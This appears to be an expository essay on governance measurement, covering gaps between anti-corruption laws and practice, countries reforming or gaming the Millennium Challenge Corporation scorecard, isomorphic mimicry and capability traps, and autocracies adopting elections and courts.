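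Uganda had the widest gap between law and practice that Global Integrity had seen. The organisation's Norah Mallaney reported that Uganda scored 99.6 out of 100 for its laws, the highest anywhere, but below the global median for enforcement. Global Integrity (2011) scored the country 98 for its legal framework, 51 for implementation and 72 overall, which it labelled "Moderate".

Several examples illustrate Uganda's 47-point gap between law and practice. The law guaranteed freedom of association and of the media. In February 2011, however, the authorities detained or arrested activists for handing out leaflets about money that the government had paid into MPs' accounts. In May, the newspaper *Ggwanga* closed after police called its offices a distribution point for inciting leaflets. Another scorecard question was whether the law required anti-corruption groups to disclose their funding. It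 did, but the scorer added that nobody minded much because the authorities didn't strictly enforce the requirement.

The two scores aren't directly comparable. Most of the legal questions take a yes or no, so a country can reach 100 by passing the right statutes, while many of the practice questions are scored from 0 to 100, with demanding criteria for the top score. Some gap is therefore normal. Rwanda's was 20 points in 2009. OECD's *Anti-Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026*, which uses its own method, reports an average of 63 percent for the strength of countries' integrity regulations and 44 percent for implementation, a gap of 19 points. Uganda's gap stands out because it was more than twice as wide.

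A single overall score hides the gap between law and practice, and rewards governments for laws they don't enforce. Global Integrity's overall figure combined questions about law with questions about practice, so Uganda's statutes pulled its score up to 72, and in the 2009 round it came out consistently ahead of Ghana, whose enforcement was much stronger. A staff article from Global Integrity blamed the pattern on governments that write laws to satisfy foreign donors. That is plausible, and Mallaney found milder gaps in several other aid recipients. But she also found them in former Soviet countries, and neither article tests the explanation against countries that got little aid. Whole organisations can also have the right name and mandate but little substance.

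### The gap in Business Ready 2025

The World Bank's replacement for Doing Business also scores law and practice separately. *Business Ready 2025* (World Bank, 2025) covers 101 economies and gives each one three scores out of 100: for the quality of its regulations, for the public services that help firms follow them, and for operational efficiency, meaning how easily firms comply and use those services in practice. Much of the efficiency score comes from surveys of about 58,000 firms.

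The averages are 66.32 for regulation, 60.03 for efficiency and 53.97 for public services. The Bank calls the difference of about six points between regulation and efficiency the "efficiency gap". Public services trail regulation by about twice as much, which suggests that many governments have written rules without building the offices and systems to run them.

| Economy | Regulation | Efficiency | Difference |
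|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 101 | 66.32 | 60.03 | 6.29 |
| Georgia | 76.99 | 77.96 | −0.97 |
| Rwanda | 72.54 | 71.47 | 1.07 |
| Indonesia | 65.61 | 59.01 | 6.60 |
| Morocco | 70.06 | 55.71 | 14.35 |
| Philippines | 73.86 | 51.45 | 22.41 |
| Bhutan | 52.19 | 66.29 | −14.10 |

Georgia, Rwanda, Indonesia and Morocco had all campaigned to climb the Doing Business ranking, so the table offers a late check on what the campaigns achieved. Georgia has the second-highest efficiency score of all 101 economies, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that it merely gamed the old index. Rwanda also does well, better than its bank-financing figure would suggest. Morocco has better rules but worse efficiency than most countries, which fits a Bank specialist's doubt that its climb had changed daily life for firms. But the gap between its rules and efficiency doesn't prove that Morocco reformed only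 on paper, since Portugal's gap is wider, at 18 points.

Of the 101 economies in the table, the Philippines has the widest gap between regulation and efficiency, with regulation ahead. About a quarter have the opposite pattern. In Singapore and Sweden, this presumably means that the state works well. South Sudan, at the bottom of the scale, also scores higher on efficiency (45.36) than on regulation (36.04), but there it may only mean that firms meet few officials who apply any rules. The gap can therefore mean different things depending on how high the two scores are.

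### Slow reforms and empty ones

Defenders of legal reform reply that law has to change before practice can. A clerk can't process a one-step registration that the statute doesn't allow, and a citizen can't appeal a refused request for a document without a legal right to it. On this view, a country partway through a real reform will have a gap between law and practice.

The reply is right about new rights and new agencies, but much weaker for red tape. Firms in most countries were already getting construction permits far faster than the law allowed, so a government that cut the legal time was often catching up with practice. The cut can still be worthwhile, because officials have less opportunity to sell faster service when the legal process is short. But actual waits will probably fall by far fewer days than the legal time does.

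The plausible lag between a law and a change in practice depends on how many people have to behave differently. If a government abolishes a fee or merges two forms at a single registry, firms should notice within months, and a survey repeated every three years, as the World Bank plans for its Business Ready economies, should detect the change the first time. Retraining judges or inspectors across a country takes longer, and five or ten years seems fair. Without a deadline, a government can keep blaming the lag for unchanged practice, so it would help if governments said when they passed a law by what year practice should have changed and by how much.

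A slow reform should also show signs well before it produces results. The ministry issues the regulations, hires the staff and pays them. People start to use the law, and the number of requests, appeals or prosecutions grows each year, even if it is still small. Some cases go against people with friends in government. In the firm surveys, the useful figure is the wait of the slowest tenth of firms, not the average. If the law has begun to bind everyone, their wait should fall and the spread between firms should narrow. If the fast firms are as fast as ever and the slow ones wait as long as before, firms are still relying on deals with officials.

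Uganda began creating its anti-corruption institutions in the early 1990s and had a near-perfect legal score before 2010, so practice has had plenty of time to catch up. Yet it scored 26 out of 100 on the Corruption Perceptions Index in 2017, according to U4's *Uganda* (2018), and 25 in the edition covered by allAfrica's *Uganda Slips Further in Latest Global Corruption Ranking* (2026). Perceptions can lag behind reality, and the 25 percent answer rate for information requests combines eight years, so it could hide an improvement. But three in four requests went unanswered up to twenty years after the law passed, which is far beyond any reasonable lag.

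## Reforming to pass the Millennium Challenge Corporation scorecard

Climbing the Doing Business ranking won a government publicity and perhaps some investment, but passing the MCC scorecard can win it a grant. MCC's main grants, called compacts, run for about five years. They averaged 4 percent of government spending and 14 percent of aid in the recipient countries with usable figures, according to the USAID Office of Inspector General's *Can Foreign Aid Create an Incentive for Good Governance?* (2014). Grants that large give a finance minister a strong reason either to reform or to game the score.

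### The rule, step by step

The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC) starts with countries whose income per person falls below a ceiling, which is $8,105 for fiscal year 2027. MCC (2026) lists 91 candidates for that year, plus 13 countries that American law bars from aid. Staff fill in a scorecard for each of the 104 with figures from outside organisations and mark each indicator pass or fail.

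For years a country had to pass at least 10 of 20 indicators (Fletcher, *Better Governance, More Equitable Growth*, 2024). These had to include Control of Corruption and either Political Rights or Civil Liberties, the last two of which MCC took from Freedom House. MCC's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* changed all of these requirements in October 2025.

| | Until fiscal 2025 | From fiscal 2026 |
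|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 20 | 22 |
| Passes needed | 10 | 11 |
| First compulsory pass | Control of Corruption | Personal Freedom |
| Second compulsory pass | Political Rights or Civil Liberties | Control of Corruption or Government Accountability |

The pass mark on most indicators is still the median of a country's income group. In fiscal 2026 the three groups had 46, 30 and 29 countries. Three indicators have fixed pass marks: inflation of 15 percent or less, more than 25 points out of 60 for Personal Freedom, and more than 17 out of 40 for Government Accountability.

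Passing doesn't guarantee a grant, because MCC's board chooses the countries and can weigh other information. Still, the vast majority of the countries it has picked for compacts had passed, according to the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. A chosen country then designs its programme with MCC, and the board has to select it again each year until both sides sign the compact.

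### Failing by standing still

In an invented group of seven countries where higher scores are better, a country has to beat the median to pass, so it can fail because its peers improved.

| Country | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 |
| B | 28 | 28 |
| C | 35 | 45 |
| D | 40 | 47 |
| E | 42 | 42 |
| F | 50 | 50 |
| G | 61 | 61 |
| Median | 40 | 45 |

Country E passes in the first year with a score of 42 against a median of 40. Then C and D reform, the median rises to 45, and E fails with the same score. E could also fail without any country reforming. If A and B grew rich enough to move to a higher income group after the first year, the median of the remaining five would be 42, and E would fail because its score would equal the median rather than exceed it.

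Measurement error makes this worse. Sarah Rose and Franck Wiebe point out in *Focus on Policy Performance* (Center for Global Development, 2015) that about half of low-income and lower-middle-income countries had corruption scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the median. Under the rule, roughly half of those countries still counted as fit for a grant and the other half as too corrupt. In 2008 the Philippines fell short on corruption while preparing a compact. Nothing suggested that corruption had got worse, but MCC said it would not sign until the country passed. Benin and Sierra Leone fell short in 2013, and the board declined to reselect either, although MCC acknowledged that neither had materially declined.

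If a country's true level of corruption sits exactly at the median, error alone decides whether it passes, and its chance in any year is one half. The board selected Liberia for a new compact in December 2024, and allAfrica reports a possible signing in December 2027, so a country on that timetable faces at least three scorecards. If the errors were independent from year to year, its chance of passing corruption on all three would be one in eight. Errors in these data probably persist, which raises that chance, but it stays below one half. This matters less now that corruption is no longer compulsory by itself.

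### Money from one body, scores from others

The World Bank compiled Doing Business while lending to and advising the countries it ranked. MCC, unusually, awards grants but leaves most of the measuring to other organisations, which partly protects the scores from pressure. In 2014 its sources included Freedom House, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Health Organization, the UN education agency UNESCO and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. A minister who wanted a better mark would have to win over several organisations, most of which had no stake in MCC's grants.

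Indicators based on counts are less independent of governments than they look. UNESCO can't know how many girls finish primary school in Liberia unless Liberian officials collect and send the figures. Under its 2014 rules, MCC also treated missing data as a fail, though it tried to fill the gaps. A ministry could therefore turn a fail into a pass by submitting the missing figures.

MCC also asks for good scores before promising money, whereas older lenders promised money first and attached conditions to later payments. Their threats to withhold those payments were seldom credible. The study in the Inspector General's report cites research showing that the World Bank had cancelled payments for broken conditions only once, in Senegal in the 1980s. By 2015, in contrast, MCC had ended or curtailed eligibility or funding for 13 of the 35 countries it had selected for compacts.

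### Did the prospect of a grant change scores?

MCC calls the reforms that its selection rules inspire the "MCC effect". Doug Johnson and Tristan Zajonc ran the first statistical test of it in 2006, using data from 2000 to 2004. After President George W. Bush announced the scheme in 2002, candidate countries improved on about 25 percent more indicators than before. They also reformed faster than richer countries that couldn't apply. But MCC had barely begun operating by 2004, and Johnson and Zajonc called the result only suggestive.

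With Gene Goldstein-Plesser, they studied the question again for the USAID Office of Inspector General, using data up to 2012. Since 2004, candidates had improved by about 0.25 standard deviations more than richer countries (a standard deviation measures how widely values are spread). But once the economists accounted for how fast each group had been reforming before MCC existed, they could no longer distinguish the gap from zero.

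Their other test compared countries just below a pass mark with countries just above it. Since the mark is arbitrary, the two groups should be similar, except that those below it still have something to gain by improving. If the prospect of a grant drives reform, the countries below the mark should improve faster over the next three years. Pooling all indicators and years, the economists found a difference of 0.01 standard deviations, give or take 0.2. Only inflation showed a significant gain, and they suspected this was due to chance because they had made many comparisons.

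This near-zero result is weaker evidence against an MCC effect than it seems. The test assumes that countries above the line can relax, but they have to keep passing. Bradley Parks found that 65 percent of the policy responses MCC inspired were in countries that already had a compact or a threshold programme, a smaller preparatory grant. If governments on both sides of the line were working equally hard, the test would show no difference between them.

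Studies of single indicators are more favourable to MCC. A 2011 study by Hannes Öhler, Peter Nunnenkamp and Axel Dreher compared the anti-corruption efforts of countries within reach of the pass mark with those of countries that had already passed or had little chance of passing. The countries within reach did more, especially in MCC's early years. Countries that passed then stopped improving, as one would expect when the reward is for passing. But a University of Wisconsin team found no compelling effect in 2013. It ran 645 comparisons and got roughly as many significant negative results as positive ones. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance would produce about 32 significant results.

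All of these statistical tests track scores or similar measures, so they can't distinguish reform from gaming. A government that inflated its scores would have shown up as a success. The absence of a large average gain is therefore evidence against both widespread reform and widespread, effective gaming, though the margins of error are wide enough to allow a fair amount of either.

### What officials said

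MCC reports on its *MCC Effect* web page that 92 percent of respondents to a 2012 survey believed the eligibility criteria had affected reform in their country. The survey had only 640 respondents across 100 countries. They were chosen because they knew MCC's work, and some were American officials. They could also answer yes even if the criteria had affected only one minor reform.

Two years after publishing those results, the same researchers published a survey that gave the opposite impression. AidData, a research group at the College of William and Mary, asked more than 40,000 officials, donor staff and others in developing countries which outside assessments had influenced their governments' reforms. MCC's scorecard ranked 89th out of 101. The Center for Global Development's *A Dive into New Data on "the MCC Effect"* (2015) notes that only 9 to 10 percent, about 4,000 people, completed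 the main questions. That is still six times as many as in the earlier survey.

Both results can be right. Most civil servants have no reason to think about MCC, but the few who run a country's application think about it constantly, and they may be enough to push through a reform. In the broader survey, the scorecard also ranked among the top three influences on family and gender, land, and infrastructure policy. Some of the scorecard's sources ranked highly on their own, including the IMF report behind its inflation figure, which came fourth overall.

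Opinion surveys can't show that a reform happened, so Parks built a dataset from documents. He worked at MCC from 2005 to 2010 and concedes in *Brokering Development Policy Change* (Parks, 2013) that this may have influenced his views, so he had a team of twelve code the public sources. Parks and Davis (2019), in *When do governments trade domestic reforms for external rewards?*, used the data to explain which governments responded. The dataset has 14,000 observations, one for each combination of country, policy area and year, and covers 118 countries from 2004 to 2010.

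Parks's *Where has the Millennium Challenge Corporation succeeded and failed to incentivize reform*, published by Brookings, reports that the scorecard had an effect in 45 of the 118 countries, or 38 percent. The effect was strongest where the president or prime minister had shown interest and where a team of technocrats had the authority to force changes through. Parks counted any discernible influence on policymaking as a response, and governments had a motive to credit MCC when American diplomats were listening. The 45 countries therefore look like an upper estimate of how many reformed because of the scorecard, at least among those that left a public record.

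### Reform, gaming or better paperwork

The Democratic Republic of Congo is one of the clearest recent cases of a government building its plans around the scorecard. *The MCC effect* (Saldinger 2024) reports that President Félix Tshisekedi adopted the criteria as a blueprint for reform, hoping to qualify for funding and improve the country's reputation. This would be gaming only if the government picked the items it could satisfy on paper and neglected the rest. A few indicators make that possible, since Women in the Economy measures laws and Business Start-Up is partly based on the number of official procedures. But a government can't pass 11 indicators through legislation alone, and the compulsory ones are based on outside judgements of how a country is run.

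Côte d'Ivoire went further. President Ouattara set up a committee in 2011 solely to make the country eligible. The country passed 5 of 20 indicators in fiscal 2012 and 14 in fiscal 2019. According to MCC, the government also revised its family code in response to the indicator on women. Under the old code, women could not obtain passports, choose jobs or head a household on the same terms as married men. The reform might not change what employers do, but a passport office can apply a new rule almost at once. The rise in passes is harder to credit to the committee, because the country was recovering from a conflict and many of its scores would have improved anyway.

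Sierra Leone was also recovering from a war, but some of its gains seem to have gone beyond paperwork. Within five years the government raised health spending from 2.2 to 3.2 percent of GDP, and immunisation rates rose from 65 to 82 percent.

The documented lobbying is about the data behind the scores. MCC staff hold more than 50 meetings a year with governments and others who want to understand a country's scores, and governments also approach the organizations that supply the figures. A committee of Liberian ministers found outdated tariffs in the trade indicator and gaps in the education data, and got both corrected. Liberia passed for the first time in 2012. Kosovo, which declared independence in 2008, at first had data for only seven indicators. By 2012 its government had worked with the compilers to double that number. Several UN agencies still didn't publish figures for Kosovo because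 it wasn't a member state, so the government learned their methods and gave MCC its own figures for four of the missing indicators. Kosovo passed in 2016.

These corrections weren't gaming if the new figures were accurate, and nothing in MCC's account suggests otherwise. However, MCC presents them as successes, and a government looking for errors has no reason to report those in its favour. If well-organised governments correct only the errors that hurt them, their scores will rise over time, and under a median rule that will push other countries below the pass mark. Kosovo also supplied its numbers directly to MCC, which bypassed the safeguard of using outside data.

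MCC designed its first threshold programmes to raise countries' scores on the indicators they were failing. In 2010 it concluded that this goal was unrealistic, partly because a narrow project can't reliably change a measure as broad as a national corruption score. That breadth also makes such scores hard for governments to game with a narrow reform.

### The agency in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Devex reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, was targeting MCC, and experts warned about the effects of a shutdown. MCC survived, but USAID, the main American aid agency, closed. *Defining the Post-USAID Era* (Collinson 2026) describes the structure of American aid as still unsettled.

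MCC's scorecard has also survived, though it was altered in October 2025. Devex reported that the changes loosened key criteria, notably on corruption. A country can now score below its group's median on corruption and still pass through its Government Accountability score, although the board says it will look closely at the reason. In November 2026 MCC released the scorecards for fiscal 2027, on which 36 of 104 countries passed. *Sierra Leone Passes 2027 MCC Scorecard* (Kamuskay, 2026) reports that the country passed exactly 11 of 22 indicators, up from 9 a year earlier. One of its passes was for inflation, which had fallen from over 28 percent to 7.6 percent. MCC did not score another indicator, on workforce training, because it had no data when it finalised the scorecard.

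The board now gives more weight to American interests. According to MCC's *Report on the Selection of Eligible Countries for Fiscal Year 2026*, the agency chose Ecuador for a compact in December 2025, citing its strong scorecard and the chance to strengthen partnerships in the Western Hemisphere. It also chose Bolivia and Guatemala for threshold programmes, for reasons that include their relations with the United States and their governments' reforms, but not their scores. This could weaken whatever incentive the scorecard provides. Parks and Davis found that countries which regularly voted with the United States at the UN were less likely to reform for MCC's sake. Parks's explanation is that their governments expected American money either way.

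## Copying the form of working institutions: isomorphic mimicry and capability traps

A government that reforms to please outsiders usually copies an anti-corruption agency, a budget law or a court building from a country where the original works. Researchers call it isomorphic mimicry when a government adopts the outward form of a working institution without its function. The term comes from biology, where an edible butterfly may escape predators because it looks like an inedible one.

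### From organisations to states

The social science version began with the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, who asked in *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000) why organisations in the same field grow so alike. They argued that the state and the professions had replaced competition as the driver of this process. Some organisations change because a body they depend on presses them to. Others don't know what works, so they copy whoever looks successful. Professionals with the same training also carry the same ideas from one employer to the next. Paradoxically, managers who each act rationally in trying to change their own organisations together make them all more similar.

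All of this happens to governments too. A lender requires a procurement law, an unsure ministry looks at its neighbour's law, and consultants with the same degrees draft both. DiMaggio and Powell claimed only that organisations copy without evidence that it will help, not that copying makes them work worse.

Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, make the stronger claim that copying can keep a state weak. They describe a capability trap, in which a state adopts reforms for decades but hardly gets better at carrying out policy. They explain how states stay weak but don't address the deeper question of why.

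They first argue that outsiders reward what is easy to report. At the end of the year, an aid agency can report how many officials it trained and which laws its partner passed, but it can much less easily report whether inspectors now carry out inspections. A ranking that scores written law creates the same incentive, with the added pressure of publicity.

Copying an institution's form is also easier than making it work. A few hundred people in a capital can pass an education law, but teaching children to read takes millions of encounters between teachers and pupils. *The Big Stuck in State Capability for Policy Implementation* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2016) illustrates this gap with an experiment by the economist Alberto Chong and three colleagues, who posted ten misaddressed letters to each of 159 countries. All of these countries had signed the same convention requiring them to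 return such letters within 30 days, so differences in written policy can't explain why Finland, Norway and Uruguay returned all ten within 90 days while 25 countries returned none.

If outsiders accept an organisation's form as proof that it works, it can survive without working. Even when it is failing, it can justify its budget by showing that it follows international best practice. People then look for remedies that leave the organisation as it is, such as a better policy, more training, more money, or a donor project with its own separate staff. India's government tried such remedies in 2001 with a national programme that paid for school buildings, teachers and training. Researchers who surveyed rural areas in 1996 had found 48 percent of teachers absent. When they returned to the same areas in 2008, enrolment was up and many buildings were better, but their preliminary figure for absence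 was still 48 percent.

The last step is what Pritchett and colleagues call premature load bearing, giving a weak organisation tasks that are too complex, too soon. Suppose a poor country's customs service collects a single flat duty. Officers have little discretion that importers would bribe them to use, and the service copes. Advisers then bring in a modern tariff with dozens of rates and exemptions. Each crate now requires a judgement that is hard to check, and importers will bribe officers for a favourable one. Once most officers take bribes, an honest officer gains nothing by refusing, and the service loses even the ability it had under the flat duty.

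The claim that overloading an organisation weakens its ability is plausible, but it is the least supported part of the argument. *Looking Like a State* does not measure an organisation's ability before and after overloading in any of its three cases. The cases do show copied forms that don't work, which is a weaker finding.

### Centuries to catch up

To show that weak states are stuck, the researchers measured state capability, meaning how well a state carries out whatever policies it has. In 2012 they rescaled three existing ratings of government performance from 1 to 10, with Somalia lowest and Singapore highest. They assumed that every country started at Somalia's level at independence. Myanmar scored 2.5, so it had gained 1.5 points in the 60 years since 1948, or 0.025 a year. At that pace it would need 300 years to gain the other 7.5 points and match Singapore. The 15 weakest countries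 would need 672 years on average.

The 2016 version combined three ratings into a score from 0 to 10 for 102 developing countries and set an easier target of 6.5, just above Uruguay's score. Only eight countries had reached it, and four of those were small oil states. Of the 77 countries in the weak and middle groups, 57 had declined since 1996.

These projections depend heavily on the trend one assumes, as Andrews and colleagues show for Guatemala, which scored 3.43 in 2012.

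| Trend assumed for Guatemala | Points a year | Year it reaches 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own trend since 1996 | −0.051 | Never |
| Its average since independence in 1839 | 0.005 | 2584 |
| The pace of the top tenth of countries | 0.032 | 2108 |

The calculation divides the remaining gap by a yearly gain that is often close to zero, so tiny changes in the gain produce large changes in the answer. Bangladesh was 3.24 points short of the target and gaining about 0.013 a year, which gives roughly 250 years. A gain of 0.023 a year would give about 140 years, and a gain of 0.003 would give 1,080. Each of these changes in the yearly gain is 0.01 points, a thousandth of the scale and far smaller than the error in any of the ratings.

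The choice of rating matters as much. In the 2012 figures, Haiti would need 583 years on one rating and 4,080 on another if it kept up its average pace since independence. Based on its record since 1985, it would need 84 years to match Singapore on corruption and would never match it on the quality of its bureaucracy. The researchers say none of these numbers is a forecast, and I would ignore the numbers of years altogether. The finding that few countries have become capable states, and that most have improved slowly or not at all, doesn't depend on them.

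A weakness of that finding is that one of its main sources, the Worldwide Governance Indicators, resets its world average to zero every year, so the scores would not move if all countries improved together. Pritchett (2025), in *Exits from the Four-Lane Highway to National Development*, replies that the underlying surveys aren't reset and show no overall progress either, and that a separate rating that is never reset has drifted slightly down. He also reports that a 2020 update found the same stagnation. This answers the technical objection well, but it doesn't address the reliance of most of these ratings on the judgement of experts and businesspeople, who may be slow to notice improvement.

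### Budgets on paper and in practice

Public budgeting can be examined more closely, because assessors look at the same list of practices in every country. Donors designed the Public Expenditure and Financial Accountability (PEFA) framework, which grades 73 features of a government's budget system from A to D. *How Far Have Public Financial Management Reforms Come in Africa?* (Andrews, 2010) converted the grades into points, from 4 for an A to 1 for a D, and compared 31 African governments.

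Andrews found that governments drew up budgets better than they carried them out, that laws and procedures were ahead of practice, and that tasks handled by a few finance ministry officials went better than tasks spread across many people elsewhere. Features with all three advantages averaged more than 2.5 points, and features with none averaged 1.9. Some of the lowest marks were for checking how the money was spent. In a seminar presentation, Andrews (2010) put external audit at 1.71 and the legislature's review of audits at 1.68.

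Mozambique, for example, had new laws and a modern electronic payment system, and by PEFA's criteria only South Africa and Mauritius had stronger budget systems in Africa. Its grades averaged a B for law and procedure but a C for practice. Officials in the spending ministries said that the new system required management skills they didn't have and that nobody had asked them what they needed.

Andrews had only one assessment for each country, so this work shows that laws were ahead of execution at one moment. It doesn't show that laws improve faster, though people often cite it for that claim. The difference of about 0.6 points between the strongest and weakest kinds of feature also reflects all three advantages together, so it doesn't show how far law alone was ahead of practice. As with Global Integrity's scorecards, some of law's lead may arise because it is easier to score highly on a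 law than on a practice.

Andrews sorted the 31 countries into five groups by performance, and the pattern fits the case for slow reform as well as it fits the theory of mimicry. The middle group was getting stronger mainly in law and in the finance ministry, while the best group was already strong in both and was working on execution. Countries that had kept up broad reform for longer also had stronger systems, as we would expect if form comes first and function follows, at least in favourable conditions. But the weakest countries tended to be unstable and dependent on minerals, and nothing in the data suggests that passing more laws would move them from form to function.

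Andrews (2010) also questions PEFA's model in *A Stock-Take on African PFM*, asking how relevant it can be if countries adopt the rules it endorses but routinely fail to carry them out.

### A courthouse in Solomon Islands

After several years of violence in Solomon Islands, a large international mission arrived in the early 2000s to restore security and justice. Its showcase projects included a modern jail and courthouse, each costing millions of dollars. Pritchett and colleagues report that officials used the courthouse twice in its first year and that the jail held a handful of inmates. Meanwhile, a backlog of 800 cases was growing, magistrates seldom visited, and the state paid its officials only when it had the money.

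The case fits the first half of the theory well. Donors paid for a courthouse, which they could photograph for a report, but the travel and salaries needed to bring a magistrate to it were underfunded. The case also shows that form is not always cheap. The courthouse cost a great deal of money, but this form was easy to adopt because outsiders paid for it and nobody in the justice system had to behave differently.

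The example does not support the second half of the theory, premature load bearing, which predicts that an organisation will collapse under its tasks, because the courthouse stood idle. One year is also a short time in which to judge a building, and the authors chose the example because it illustrated their point. There is no sign that the government was trying to fool anyone, and the mission may well have believed that judges would come once the courthouse was built.

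State-builders also tend to assume that they are starting from nothing, which makes copying look like the only choice. After *Confronting capability traps* (Curtain 2011) summarised the theory for aid workers in the Pacific, an adviser in Timor-Leste replied with figures from three government directorates. Of their 63 staff, 48 percent had done similar jobs in the Indonesian civil service before independence, for 6.3 years on average. Few had been managers, but a reform could have built on their experience.

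### Copies that came to work

Governments have often copied foreign institutions successfully. Krause (2013), in *Of institutions and butterflies*, points to Japan in the late nineteenth century, which took its postal system from Britain, its police from France and its army from Prussia. Chile and Mexico borrowed budgeting ideas from richer countries and fitted them to their own systems. In the 1990s Swedish officials looked at an academic index of budget institutions, disliked being grouped with Italy, and reformed. The index, which measured formal rules, helped bring about a reform that Krause counts as a success.

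The three researchers accept that some things, such as vaccines, can be copied outright, but they object to transplanting courts, schools and bureaucracies. Japan copied that kind of institution too, and the important difference seems to be that it then adapted what it had copied. An outsider scoring Japan's new police force in its first year couldn't have distinguished it from one that would never function properly.

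Krause separates governments that copy sincerely from those that copy insincerely because money depends on it, and he calls the second kind gaming. He thinks a minister who adopts a useless plan to get debt relief is acting sensibly, since the plan is cheaper than raising taxes. But intent is hard to prove, because a sincere reformer who runs out of money and a cynic who never meant to spend any both leave an empty agency.

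He considers institutional ventriloquism worse than either. The government is too fragmented to intend anything, and foreign advisers plan and carry out the reform through it. A study of eight countries recovering from conflict found that seven had tried to introduce multi-year budgets, often before they could keep to a one-year budget, and that one of the seven had succeeded.

Terence Wood, who had worked for New Zealand's aid programme, argued in Devpolicy's *Isomorphic mimicry* (2011) that health and education had improved in most of the poorest countries despite their poor governance, so imitation might help states govern well enough. Pritchett partly concedes the point for income. Income per person in Bangladesh grew by 4.3 percent a year between 1996 and 2022, while the country's capability score rose by less than one point out of 100. But he replies that weak states have both the slowest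 and the fastest growth, and that hardly any country without mineral wealth has become rich while its state stayed weak.

### Starting from a problem

In 2012 the researchers favoured paying governments for results and letting them choose the method. Wood thought this would fail, because leaders in the worst-governed countries often can't improve services even when they want the money, and the neediest would then lose aid.

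In *Building State Capability* (2017), Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock turn their later remedy, problem-driven iterative adaptation (PDIA), into a practical method. Local officials choose a problem they want to solve, and their superiors let them depart from the usual procedure. The officials try something small, look at the result, adjust and try again. What works then spreads through other officials who have the same problem. In Solomon Islands, a team might have begun with the 800 waiting cases, paid for one magistrate's travel for three months, and counted how many cases that cleared before anybody designed a building. The reasoning is that an organisation becomes capable by succeeding at things.

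There is much less evidence for problem-driven iterative adaptation (PDIA) than for the problem it is meant to solve. Andrews and colleagues presented it in 2016 as a new hypothesis, and national capability scores are too coarse to test it. Capability can vary widely within one state, as in their example of India, which put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars while its schools and clinics struggled. A national average would barely change if one office learned to do its job. A fair test would compare similar offices that did and did not use the method, and would account for the likelihood that the keenest officials volunteer first.

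A government that takes this route may also score lower. Andrews expects well-designed reforms in difficult countries to look unorthodox, and a standard assessment checklist has no item for a travelling magistrate.

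## Elections, legislatures and courts in autocracies

Autocrats also copy institutions, and some of the most prominent ones they copy come from democracies. Most of today's autocracies hold multiparty elections, and many also have a court with the formal power to strike down laws. A democracy index could give a country a higher score for having such institutions even if voters can never use them to change the government.

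V-Dem counts 92 autocracies among 179 countries at the end of 2025, 57 electoral and 35 closed. Our World in Data's *Political regime* (2026) defines an electoral autocracy as a country whose citizens have the right to choose their chief executive and legislature in multiparty elections, but lack some of the freedoms, such as expression and association, that would make those elections free and fair. Citizens of a closed autocracy lack even that right. Electoral autocracies are home to 46 percent of the world's people and closed ones to 28 percent. Because the line between democracy and autocracy is blurry, V-Dem gives a plausible range of 84 to 105 autocracies.

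The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way use a narrower term, competitive authoritarianism, for regimes in which the opposition seriously competes and can win, but the government abuses its power so much that the competition is unfair.

### How the institutions spread

Dictators had legislatures long before the Cold War ended. Between 1946 and 1996, civilian dictators ruled with a legislature 92.5 percent of the time, and monarchs and military rulers about 60 percent, according to Gandhi and Przeworski's *Authoritarian Institutions and the Survival of Autocrats* (2007). Competition between parties spread later, after 1990.

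*The New Competitive Authoritarianism* (Levitsky and Way, 2020) attributes the rise of competitive authoritarian regimes to about fifteen years in which the United States and Europe had no serious rival. Outright dictatorship became too hard to sustain for any state without nuclear weapons, oil or a huge domestic market. In Cambodia, for example, intense foreign pressure forced Hun Sen's government to legalise the opposition and hold competitive elections. Levitsky and Way counted 35 competitive authoritarian regimes in the early 1990s. Many were in poor countries with weak states and tiny middle classes, where most research would have predicted outright dictatorship.

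Courts don't fit this timetable so neatly. The best-studied case, Egypt's Supreme Constitutional Court, dates from 1979.

### A facade for audiences

*The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (Hyde 2011) explains why rulers who intend to rig elections invite foreign observers. Governments want benefits from abroad, such as aid, investment, trade and prestige, and donors give more to countries that seem to be democratising. Because donors can't see a ruler's intentions, they look for behaviour that is easy for a sincere democrat but risky for a cheat, such as inviting observers. Once sincere democrats did this routinely, cheats had to imitate them. Their dilemma is that they may be caught if they invite observers but look guilty if they refuse.

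The history fits. When the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista asked for observers in 1958, the Organization of American States and the United Nations said they lacked the facilities to supervise elections. By 2006, international observers attended more than 80 percent of the world's elections. When Iran held a disputed election without them in 2009, foreign leaders treated their absence as grounds for suspicion. Vladimir Putin, Robert Mugabe and Slobodan Milošević all sought reputable observers, though many rulers who did so went on to face condemnation for fraud. (Some autocrats later found friendlier observers.)

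This is good evidence about observers but weaker evidence about elections. Hyde suggests that the same logic may explain why nearly every country now holds national elections, but autocrats could have other reasons for holding them.

If rulers hold elections only as a facade for foreign donors, they should stop holding them, or at least stop allowing real opponents, when foreign pressure weakens. Western pressure did weaken in the 2000s, as China and Russia offered alternative support and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and the 2008 financial crisis damaged Western prestige. In Cambodia, Hun Sen responded by banning the main opposition party and jailing or exiling its leaders. But of the 35 regimes that Levitsky and Way had identified, only five had become full autocracies by 2019, while fifteen were democracies and fifteen were still competitive authoritarian.

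They attribute this resilience partly to public support for elections and partly to the weakness of rulers. People in most countries value the ability to vote out a bad government, and many will protest to defend it. A ruler with an unpaid army and a party that barely exists can't shut down the opposition even if he wants to. In 2019, 21 of the 32 competitive authoritarian regimes were in Africa, which has the world's weakest states. In Kyrgyzstan in 2010, a few thousand lightly armed protesters overwhelmed the police and brought down the president. Electoral competition in such countries is real, and the ruler would end it if he could, so it's misleading to call the elections a facade.

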